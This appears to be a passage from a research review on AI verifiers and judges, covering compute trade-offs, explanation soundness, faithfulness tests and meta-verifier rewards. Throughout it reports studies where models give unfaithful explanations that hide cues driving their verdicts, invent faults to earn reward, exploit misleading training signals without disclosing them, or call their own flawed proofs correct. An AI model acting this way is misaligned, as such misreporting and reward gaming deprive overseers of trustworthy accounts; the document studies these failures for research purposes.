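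Whether extra candidates help depends on how often the policy model is right. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being correct, 16 candidates include a correct one 56% of the time, 24 candidates 71%, and 56 candidates 94%. If each attempt has a 30% chance, 16 candidates include a correct one more than 99% of the time. The only remaining difficulty is then choosing it, so a better verifier helps more than extra candidates.

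*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how long verification takes on problems from AIME 2025. On one GPU, a 32B policy model took 783 seconds to write 16 solutions. A 1.5B scorer judged them in 0.83 seconds, while Heimdall, a 32B verifier that explains its verdicts, took 1,826 seconds to judge all 16 twice. In the time it took to write the solutions and judge them with Heimdall, the policy model could have written nearly 60 solutions.

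### Results at equal computation

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the trade-off as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Here C is the total computation, in units of one solution. S is the number of solutions, V is the number of explanations per solution, and λ is the length of an explanation relative to a solution. In the example with 2,000-token solutions, λ is 0.5 or 2.5, so 16 solutions with one explanation each take as much computation as 24 or 56 solutions without explanations.

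In a test on 128 MATH problems, a Llama-3.1-8B verifier trained to explain its verdicts on whole solutions matched a majority vote with a quarter as many solutions when it wrote 32 explanations for each. That comparison leaves out the computation spent on explanations. If each explanation takes twice as much computation as a solution (λ = 2), generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes 65 times as much computation as generating it alone. With explanations counted, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

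This comparison has no verdict-only verifier. It helps a developer decide whether to pay for explanations, but can't establish whether explanations beat bare verdicts.

Montgomery and colleagues did include one. Their 1.5B scorer was poor on its own. With 32 candidates per AIME 2025 problem, choosing the top-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. It became useful once they combined its scores with the vote. They chose the answer a with the highest value of

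$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

where r̄ₐ is the average score of the solutions that give answer a, nₐ is the number of such solutions, N is the total, and α is 0.5. Suppose 20 of 32 solutions agree on one answer and average 0.6, while two agree on another and average 0.9. The popular answer gets 0.52 and the rare one 0.32, so a few overconfident scores can't outweigh a large majority. This rule reached 69.1%.

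Heimdall used the same rule with its own scores. At equal computation, the small scorer led by 6.1% with a budget worth about eight solutions and by 2.5% with one worth about 16. Two explanations per solution worked better only above a budget of about 35 solutions, or 22.5 minutes on the team's hardware. The lead reported in the abstract depends heavily on the chosen budget. It was 15.3% at 13.8 minutes but 2.8% at 15.7 minutes.

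These totals are a fair guide to the compute required, but they are weak evidence about the effect of explaining because the two verifiers also differ in size and training. Heimdall used nearly 76 times as much arithmetic as the scorer to judge 32 solutions once. Its parameter count alone accounts for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only three or four for the explanations.

### More computation or better reasons?

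A language model runs once for every token it writes, so a verifier that explains its verdict does more computation than one that gives only the verdict. Any improvement in the verdict could come from the extra computation or from the reasons in the explanation.

Some of the improvement clearly comes from generating many explanations for each solution. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained verdict-only and explaining verifiers from the same base models. In mathematics, the explaining verifiers selected better answers when they averaged their verdicts over 16 explanations per solution. With only a few explanations, the explaining step verifier sometimes did worse than the verdict-only verifiers at judging whether solutions were correct.

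Removing a verifier's explanation also removes the computation used to generate it, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a 1.7B model learns to solve problems and to verify its solutions. When the researchers turned off its reasoning during verification, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps, and its verdicts became significantly less accurate. Using 500 tokens for some other useful computation might also have prevented this loss of accuracy.

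To separate the benefit of training on explanations from the benefit of writing them at test time, researchers could train a verifier on explanations and then run it without them. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) does this for classifiers on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The model trains on written reasons, but at test time a separate classification head gives the answer without generating text. Accuracy fell when the reasons were left out of training or attached to the wrong examples, so their content mattered. Classifying this way was 96 to 142 times faster than writing the reasoning first.

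If step verifiers behave the same way, developers could get part of the benefit of explanations with no more compute than a score alone requires. But SuperGLUE's short questions are very different from olympiad solutions, where a verifier may need to work through the algebra each time.

None of the main comparisons meets all four conditions of a fair test:

| Comparison | Base model | Labels | Training method | Computation |
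|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepWiser, with and without explanations | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Rahman and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Lee and colleagues | Same | Same source, different filtering | Supervised, but with different targets | Different |
| Raychev and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | Same |

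### When explaining is worth paying for

Explanations help most when the verifier can already reason well. They helped StepWiser's 7B judge far more than its 1.5B one, but size alone isn't enough. The 14B general-purpose model in *ScalePRM* did worse on ProcessBench with explanations than without them. Training a model for verification also reduces the computation it needs. Singhi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned 8B verifier matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt, using as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

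On easy problems, most candidates agree on the right answer, so a vote will find it. On the hardest MATH problems, verification with explanations improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, which was harder than anything in the verifier's training data, it almost doubled the vote's accuracy but took 256 times the computation. Explanations can help most on hard problems, but Singhi and colleagues didn't test whether a good verdict-only verifier would have found the same rare answers with less computation.

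On unfamiliar subjects, the evidence favours explanations of whole solutions over explanations of steps. Lee and colleagues tested verifiers on 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The step verifier that gave explanations did worse than the verdict-only verifiers, while a verifier that judged the whole solution and explained its verdict did best overall.

The step verifier had two disadvantages. A language model had supplied its step labels, and filtering out explanations that didn't match those labels removed many long solutions. This left 94,000 training explanations, compared with 172,000 for the whole-solution verifier, and they covered shorter solutions than those in the test. The step verifier also stopped at the first error, so it rejected solutions whose later steps corrected that error. Such a rejection may be a sound judgement of the step, but it counts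 as a mistake when the goal is to pick right answers.

Both types of explaining verifier outperformed the verdict-only ones on medical and legal exams, which none of the verifiers had trained on. They also lost much less accuracy when trained on a single subject, so explanations seem most worthwhile where labels are scarce. However, the explaining verifiers took 60 to 115 times as long to judge one solution.

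Current evidence suggests that a scorer that uses little computation, combined with a vote, is the better choice when there is only enough computation for a few dozen candidates. Explanations become worthwhile once extra candidates stop adding new right answers. Even then, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew faster with computation than the best number of explanations per solution. They estimate that a developer with ten times the computation should sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and generate about 2.5 times as many explanations for each. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and explanations would become worthwhile with less computation if a verifier needed fewer or shorter ones.

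## Can the verdict be right and the explanation wrong?

A verifier can reach the right verdict and still give a bad explanation. The explanation may be unsound, citing a fault the step doesn't have or missing the one it does. It may also be unfaithful, meaning it leaves out what led the verifier to its verdict.

In the earlier example, the faulty step 3x − 4 = 18 came from the equation 3(x − 4) = 18. A verifier that rejects the step and explains that "the 18 should be 16" gives the right verdict with an unsound explanation. Another verifier might read the whole solution, which ends in x = 22/3, and lean towards rejecting the step because school exercises like this usually have whole-number answers. If it then writes that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, its explanation is sound but unfaithful, because it doesn't mention that the fractional answer led to the rejection.

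An explanation can also be faithful but unsound. A verifier might misread 3(x − 4) as 3x − 4, give that reading in its explanation, and approve the step because of it.

Anyone who knows the algebra can check whether an explanation is sound by reading the step. Checking whether it is faithful takes experiments on the verifier, because the text alone doesn't show what caused the verdict. The usual benchmarks measure neither soundness nor faithfulness. ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of harder open-ended mathematics, grade verdicts and the position of the first error but not explanations.

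Developers know that a correct label can come with a wrong or incomplete explanation. Rahman and colleagues list this among the faults to look for in the prompt they used to make a model review its own checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how such explanations arise when a model judges an exchange between a proposer and a critic. When shown both sides' opening arguments, the judge gpt-oss tended to restate a claim as if it had checked it, even when its verdict was right. This tendency depends on the model, since two Qwen3.5 models worked through the problem themselves for nearly every correct verdict.

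### Grading the explanation as well as the verdict

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of soundness. Its test, VerifierBench, has 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. Experts with doctoral training read each whole proof and marked errors as fatal if they break the argument, or recoverable if they need only a small correction.

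One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which can be fixed. The fatal error is in step 9, which shows that any shortest curve must be a circle and concludes that the circle is shortest, without proving that a shortest curve exists. A verifier that noticed only the sign error would be right to reject the proof but would miss the reason it fails.

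To grade explanations, the team gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, the verifier's output and the expert's annotation. This meta-verifier doesn't judge the proof again. It checks whether the verifier blamed the right steps for the right reasons, then awards one of four scores:

- 1 for a correct verdict with every relevant error found and no significant false claims
- 0.75 for a correct rejection that finds the first fatal error but misses a smaller one or adds a limited false claim
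- 0.5 for a correct rejection with a poor explanation, such as one that misses the fatal error
- 0 for a wrong verdict

For the circle proof, a verifier that cites both errors gets 1, one that cites only step 9 gets 0.75, and one that cites only step 5 gets 0.5. The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time. It was among the weakest models tested when it had to judge the proofs itself, so comparing an explanation with an expert's is evidently much easier than finding the error.

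The table shows six of the eleven models. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs, with explanations graded. The credit column shows the graded score on invalid proofs divided by the verdict-only score.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs, verdict only | Invalid proofs, explanation graded | Credit per correct rejection | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
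| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 0.77 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 | 55.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 0.83 | 47.9 |

Across all eleven models, grading the explanation lowers the score on invalid proofs by 12.3 points on average. GPT-5.5-xhigh falls from 73.3 to 55.1, so the explanations for its correct rejections received an average grade of about 0.75 out of 1. Because the grading allows partial credit, this does not mean that a quarter of them were bad. Every explanation could have found the fatal error and missed something smaller, or half could have been perfect and half poor, so the share of poor ones could be anywhere from zero to about a half.

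GPT-5.5 at its lower "high" setting has an average credit of 0.73, so by the same arithmetic, at least about 9% of its correct rejections had poor explanations. Claude-Opus-4.8 has the best average, but it rejected few of the invalid proofs, and those may have been the ones with the most obvious errors.

A verifier that accepts a valid proof gets full credit whatever explanation it writes, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the verifier's reasons for accepting are sound.

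Kong and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping proofs on which repeated checks by one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, disagreed. Ordinary proofs should therefore produce fewer errors. Annotators could also see model-written assessments of each proof. They were instructed not to trust these assessments, but may still have been influenced by them.

The errors differed between models. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases, it treated something like a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error, so both its verdict and its explanation were wrong. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, about two-thirds of which contained reasoning errors such as an unjustified leap.

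Being able to write proofs helps with only part of checking them. In the companion test, ProverBench, models try to prove 245 theorems. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on those at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. On 31 problems that appear in both tests, proving ability correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but only weakly with the balanced score (0.21), since some of the better provers also rejected many valid proofs.

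### Rewarding a verifier for its reasons

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B with GRPO to grade proofs for ProverBench. They collected about 2,000 expert annotations and used a meta-verifier's score as the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier system for proofs, also uses a meta-verifier, which penalises invented faults.

Suppose the verifier rejects the same flawed proof four times and the meta-verifier scores its explanations 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. If the reward depended only on the verdict, all four responses would earn 1 and the verifier would learn nothing from them. When the reward also depends on the explanation scores, the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training makes the two poor explanations less likely.

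Training can still reward a bad explanation. If the verifier rejects the proof once for an invented reason and approves it three times, the rejection receives a reward of 0.5 and the approvals receive 0, so training reinforces the invented reason.

Most of the hard proofs that experts annotated were invalid, which pushed the verifier towards rejecting everything. To counter this, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, checked the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as valid examples. The finished pipeline checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time.

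The team tested each addition on 94 held-out proofs, scoring verdicts only:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Extra annotated proofs added | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired valid proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
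| Eight checks, all must accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

Rewarding the reasons raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs by 4.8 points without lowering the acceptance rate for valid ones. This is weak evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts, because if about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, 4.8 points is only two or three proofs. Adding the repaired proofs helped far more. The comparison scores only verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the explanations improved, although the reward was meant to improve them.

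The last addition shows that checks by the same verifier are far from independent. A single check accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If eight checks made their mistakes independently, they would almost never all accept the same invalid proof, yet the pipeline still accepted 15%. Eight explanations approving the same proof are therefore much weaker evidence that it is valid than eight independent ones would be.

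### Reasons that match people's reasons

When a model judges style or helpfulness, there is no fatal error to find, so researchers compare its reasons with the ones people gave. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does this with a measure called rationale consistency. The paper examines preferences between two whole answers and does not cover individual reasoning steps.

The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences between pairs of answers. GPT-5 split each expert's written reasons into separate points, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. The model under test lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. An evaluating model then scores how well each human reason matches each generated one, from 0 to 1, and pairs them off to get the highest total, using each reason at most once. If Sₖ is that total for pair k and hₖ is the number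 of human reasons, rationale consistency over N pairs is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}$$

In one example, a user asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred answer B, noting that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 matched three of the expert's four points and scored 0.75. o3-mini scored 0 after praising B's emojis and the heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters, without counting the characters in the advertisements.

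The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini agreed with human preferences about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

The team then trained a reward model in two ways and measured its reasons before and after. Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
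| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Verdict-only training also raised the share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other, from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the combined reward, the share was 0.05%. Such praise is easy to write and hard to get wrong, which may be why it becomes more common when the reward doesn't depend on it.

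The combined reward multiplies a verdict score of 1 or 0 by a score for the reasons, so it is zero if the verdict is wrong or none of the reasons match the human ones. The reasons score is higher when the matching reasons come earlier. Each matching reason adds the fraction of generated reasons up to and including it that match, and the total is divided by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and three generated ones, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, if the first and third generated reasons match, and (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29, if the second and third do.

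On two benchmarks of preference judgements, a 14B model trained with the combined reward had an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 76.8% when trained on the verdict alone. For a 30B model, the figures were 84.6% and 80.3%. These gains are larger and better supported than the gain for proofs.

A model can score 0.4 even when fewer than 60% of its reasons are false, because a true reason that the expert left out doesn't raise the score, and five reasons can cover at most 71% of a seven-point list. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a system hiding its aims. The paper's results show shallow reasons, which a model can give without having a hidden aim.

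The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the model then gave verdicts that were inconsistent with them. So even reasons that match an expert's may be unfaithful, meaning that they have little to do with the verdict beside them.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Pan and colleagues, in their survey of reward models, define faithfulness as how closely written reasoning corresponds to the computation that produced the answer. They separate it from correctness and from persuasiveness, since a convincing derivation can be correct and still be invented after the fact. Nobody can yet read the computation directly, so every test relies on how the model behaves when researchers interfere:

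| Test | What researchers do | Sign of an unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Cut the explanation short or change a claim in it | The verdict stays the same |
| Planted cue | Add an irrelevant hint or label to the input | The verdict follows the cue, but the explanation doesn't mention it |
| Confidence tracking | Measure the probability of the verdict as the explanation grows | The probability has settled before the explanation begins |
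| Forced verdict | Fix a wrong verdict and let the model write the explanation | The model defends the wrong verdict |

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) swaps parts of the written explanation. It also replaces the activations that the explanation produces inside the model and measures whether the verdict's logits change.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how LLaDA, a language model that can fill in missing text in any order, justifies forced verdicts when checking claims against evidence. With a wrong verdict fixed in place, LLaDA wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer in 44% of cases. In another 37% it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts. Forcing a verdict is artificial, but the result shows that a model can readily supply reasons for a conclusion it didn't reach by reasoning.

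Each test can miss something. Suppose an untidy layout causes a verifier to write a complaint about the algebra, and the verifier then rejects the step because of that complaint. Deleting the complaint would change the verdict, so the explanation would pass the alteration test even though the layout caused the complaint. A planted cue would expose the layout's influence, but only if the researchers thought to test the layout.

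### Cues that the explanation leaves out

The clearest evidence against models used as judges comes from planted cues. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models compare two answers or stories with made-up labels, then swapped the labels while keeping the texts fixed. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, the labels dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping them shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the "new" text and Gemini's by 4%. The explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness, but never the date.

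*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to more models and cues and reached the same general conclusion. Its results for gender labels deserve less weight because those labels shifted the verdicts by only a few points, so there was little influence for the explanations to mention.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a broader set of cue tests on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, each model compared two summaries that had the same content in different words. A language model had written both, but the researchers labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program. They then reversed the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges or removed them.

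They compared an ordinary prompt with two others. In one, the structured prompt, they ask the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes with quotations, then has to score the summaries from those notes alone and can't edit the notes.

Judges first gave verdicts on summaries with reversed labels, and the researchers then revealed the true labels. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. Part of the stability under Proof-Before-Preference probably comes from ties. Without labels, judges using it called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, which is the sensible answer for summaries with the same content, while judges using the ordinary prompt called almost none equal.

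Padding one summary with redundant text tests the explanations more directly. The first column below gives the share of verdicts that moved towards the padded summary, and the second gives the share of explanations whose wording matched the cue, for instance by praising detail:

| Prompt | Verdicts moved towards padding | Explanations that matched the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4–11% | 30–55% |
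| Structured | 9–14% | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2% | 15–26% |

The structured prompt did worst, so asking for reasons under sensible headings does not by itself protect against wrong explanations. This may be because the prompt, as printed, asks for the verdict before the explanation, as the ordinary prompt does. The written explanation therefore could not have produced the verdict.

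Other results in the paper are harder to interpret. With the ordinary prompt, all the shifts under true labels were towards the summary that the label favoured, but almost none were when the labels were reversed. If the judges were following the labels, they should have shifted towards the favoured summary in both cases. A judge that shifted towards the same summary whenever it saw a label, regardless of which summary the label favoured, would produce this pattern.

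Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the verdict stayed the same. Under their formula, a change of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5 between the two explanations. Texts about the same summaries are rarely so dissimilar, so the figure may measure something else. The paper adds to the evidence that cues change verdicts, but its figures for explanations are rough and have no confidence intervals.

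### What is known about step verifiers

All of these cue tests concern judges of whole answers, summaries or stories. Direct faithfulness tests of step verifiers are hard to find and may not exist yet.

The survey by Pan and colleagues comes closer to mathematics, but it covers the reasoning that reward models judge, not the explanations that verifiers write. It cites a 2025 study by Ferreira and colleagues in which reward models gave high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Also in 2025, Chua and Evans found that models trained with rewards for their full written reasoning preferred unfaithful responses to faithful ones, for every model and cue tested. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure. But Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit a misleading signal, the models didn't mention the signal any more often.

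Training a verifier on the quality of its explanations, with a reward based only on text, may make the explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. The meta-verifier in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* reduces this risk because it compares explanations with expert annotations, which a fluent but wrong explanation shouldn't match. It still can't detect when a correct explanation played no part in the verdict.

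The nearest work on step verifiers is *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies verifiers that reason before they judge. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a judgement is correct. It also adds steering vectors to those activations to change how the verifier behaves. If an internal level of strictness can decide a borderline case, an explanation that mentions only a missing justification omits part of the cause. However, steering may also change what the verifier writes, so it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

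A simple, direct test would be to add a note to both faulty and correct steps saying that a teacher had already approved the solution. Researchers could then count how often the verdict changes and how often the explanation mentions the note. The redundant and reordered steps in *EST-PRM*, which changed the scores of verdict-only verifiers, would also work as cues.

### Why writing the explanation first isn't enough

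When a verifier writes its explanation before its verdict, the explanation can at least affect the verdict. In GenPRM's cosine example, the code's output turned an approval into a rejection. But a model can reach a verdict while reading the step and then write an explanation that leads to it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often something like this happens in models that solve problems. They cut the reasoning off after each token k and made the model answer at once. If pₖ is the probability of its final answer at that point and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

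$$CIR = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If the answer's probability stays at 0.9 throughout the reasoning, the score is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest, the score is about 0.27 bits.

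The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with rewards for the answer alone. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The model hardly used its reasoning on tasks where both causal importance and the reasoning's usefulness to another model were low. Training it to answer those tasks immediately gave similar accuracy, with an average difference of about five points.

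Training first on worked reasoning from a stronger model prevented the decline on eight of the worst tasks. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at around 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, with no clear loss of accuracy.

The result may not carry over to verifiers. *StepWiser*'s 7B judge did much worse without its explanations, so it was probably using them, if only as extra computation. But a verdict has two possible values and is easy to guess, and Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no ones. Explanations are most likely to play no part in the verdict when a step is easy, since a verifier can recognise a mistake like 7 × 8 = 54 without writing anything.

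An unfaithful explanation may still be enough for a student. If the verifier writes that 3(x − 4) expands to 3x − 12, the student can confirm this in a few seconds and correct the step, even if the answer 22/3 triggered the rejection. But the explanation would mislead a developer who wants to predict the verifier's next mistake. It suggests that the verifier checks brackets, when in fact the verifier is biased against fractions and may also reject a correct solution to 3x = 22.

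## How can explanations be made to hold up?

A verifier trained only on its verdicts can keep giving false reasons as long as the verdicts are right. To prevent this, researchers have tried grading the explanation during training, so that a bad reason lowers the verifier's reward. They have also tried putting the explanation in a form that can be checked separately, such as a logic program or a list of named criteria.

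### Rewarding only faults that exist

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) describe a verifier they trained for written proofs. It reads a whole proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof as a whole, without labelling each step. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error.

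The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write and refine proofs, and paid experts to score a sample. At first, the verifier's reward was a format check multiplied by 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's. So the verifier could invent a fault in a flawed proof, give the right score and still earn the full reward.

To close the loophole, the team added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade becomes a third factor:

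$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose an expert has scored a proof 0. The table shows three possible responses, all in the right format, with invented meta-verifier grades:

| Verifier's response | Score reward | Meta grade | Reward without meta term | Reward with meta term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 for a real fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 for an invented error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
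| Finds the real error but calls it minor and scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the meta term, inventing an error earns twice the reward of finding the real one and underrating it. The meta term reduces the reward for an invented error to zero. The reward that Kong and colleagues used with their meta-verifier was less strict, since it still gave half marks to a correct rejection with a poor explanation.

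Human experts also graded a sample of the first verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to predict those grades. The team then trained the final verifier on both tasks, so one model can judge proofs and review judgements of them.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the project measured that quality with the same meta-verifier that had supplied the training reward. If 15% of a verifier's analyses are bad and the meta-verifier misses a fifth of them, training that removed every bad analysis it could detect would still leave 3% bad, and the meta-verifier would detect none of them. Training could also raise that 3%, because analyses with undetected fabrications would still earn the full reward. Expert grades for analyses from before and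 after training would be better evidence.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, reports a larger improvement with the same three-factor reward: verifiers invent issues "19% of the time" without meta-verification and 4% with it. The paper doesn't give a sample size or dataset for these figures, explain who decided which issues were invented, or specify whether 19% is a share of all issues or of all outputs.

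Another problem is that Ball's method uses the meta-verifier to delete issues it marks as invalid. If the same model also counted the issues, the rate would fall automatically. The figures are therefore too poorly documented to show how well meta-verification works.

Meta-verification has gaps even when the meta-verifier is accurate. It reviews the faults a verifier lists, so it offers little check on approvals, which list none. Like the version Kong and colleagues used, it also can't show whether a sound explanation is faithful.

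Applying the method to step verifiers would raise another difficulty. ThinkPRM's training chains contain about eight verdicts each. If each explanation had an independent 90% chance of being sound, all eight would be sound only 43% of the time. A reward for the whole chain would then often be zero because of one unsound explanation, so developers would probably have to reward each step's explanation separately.

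### Labelling new proofs without experts

As a proof-writing model improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and expert labels become slower to collect. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof n times. Whenever an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier reviews it m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm it. The label depends on the analyses that gave the lowest score:

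- If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that lowest score.
- If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
- In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose three of eight analyses score a proof 0 and the other five score it 1, and the reviews confirm two of the three. If a label of 0 requires two confirmed analyses (k = 2), the proof gets that label. If it requires three, the proof is sent to an expert or dropped from the training set.

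Repeating the analysis helps because one valid objection outweighs many approvals. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of detecting a subtle error, at least one of 64 analyses would detect it 99.9% of the time. But analyses by one model share blind spots, as Kong and colleagues' repeated checks showed. If the verifier always misses an error, the flawed proof would also enter the new training data labeled as correct, which could entrench the blind spot.

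The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but don't give the rate of agreement.

The team also used the verifier's scores to train the model that writes the proofs. That model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. To discourage this, the team made it assess each proof it wrote, and weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model lists its faults accurately, and 0 if the model calls it perfect.

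For the hardest problems, the team started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 analyses in all. The model then rewrote the best proofs using the analyses, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
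| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These results were impressive for late 2025, and the fully solved problems were the ones whose proofs passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that the verifier's approval was a useful sign of correctness when repeated that many times. The results are weaker evidence for the meta term, because the team didn't train a second proof writer with a verifier that lacked it.

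The paper also compares single attempts on 91 easier problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project's own verifier graded these attempts, and the model had been trained to score well with it.

### Training against reference critiques

A meta-verifier can be more reliable if it has a good explanation to compare with. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for reward models that choose the better of two whole answers. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply has bullet points.

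Lai and colleagues measure "spurious correctness" as the share of correct preferences whose reasons don't match a reference critique. A grading model extracts the decisive points from the reference, checks whether the reward model's explanation covers them, and outputs yes or no. During training, the reward is 1 if the preference is right and the reasons match, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows a 14B model on HelpSteer3, the collection of expert preferences described earlier:

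| Training | Right preference | Right preference with matching reasons | Mismatched reasons among right preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| Reward for the preference alone | 75.5% | 40.1% | 46.9% |
| Reward for preference and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 29.2% |

Rewarding only the preference made the 14B model's reasons worse on all three test sets, but an 8B model's mismatch rate on HelpSteer3 fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. Rewarding the reasons as well lowered the mismatch rate for both sizes on every set, although more than a quarter of the 14B model's correct HelpSteer3 preferences still lacked a matching reason.

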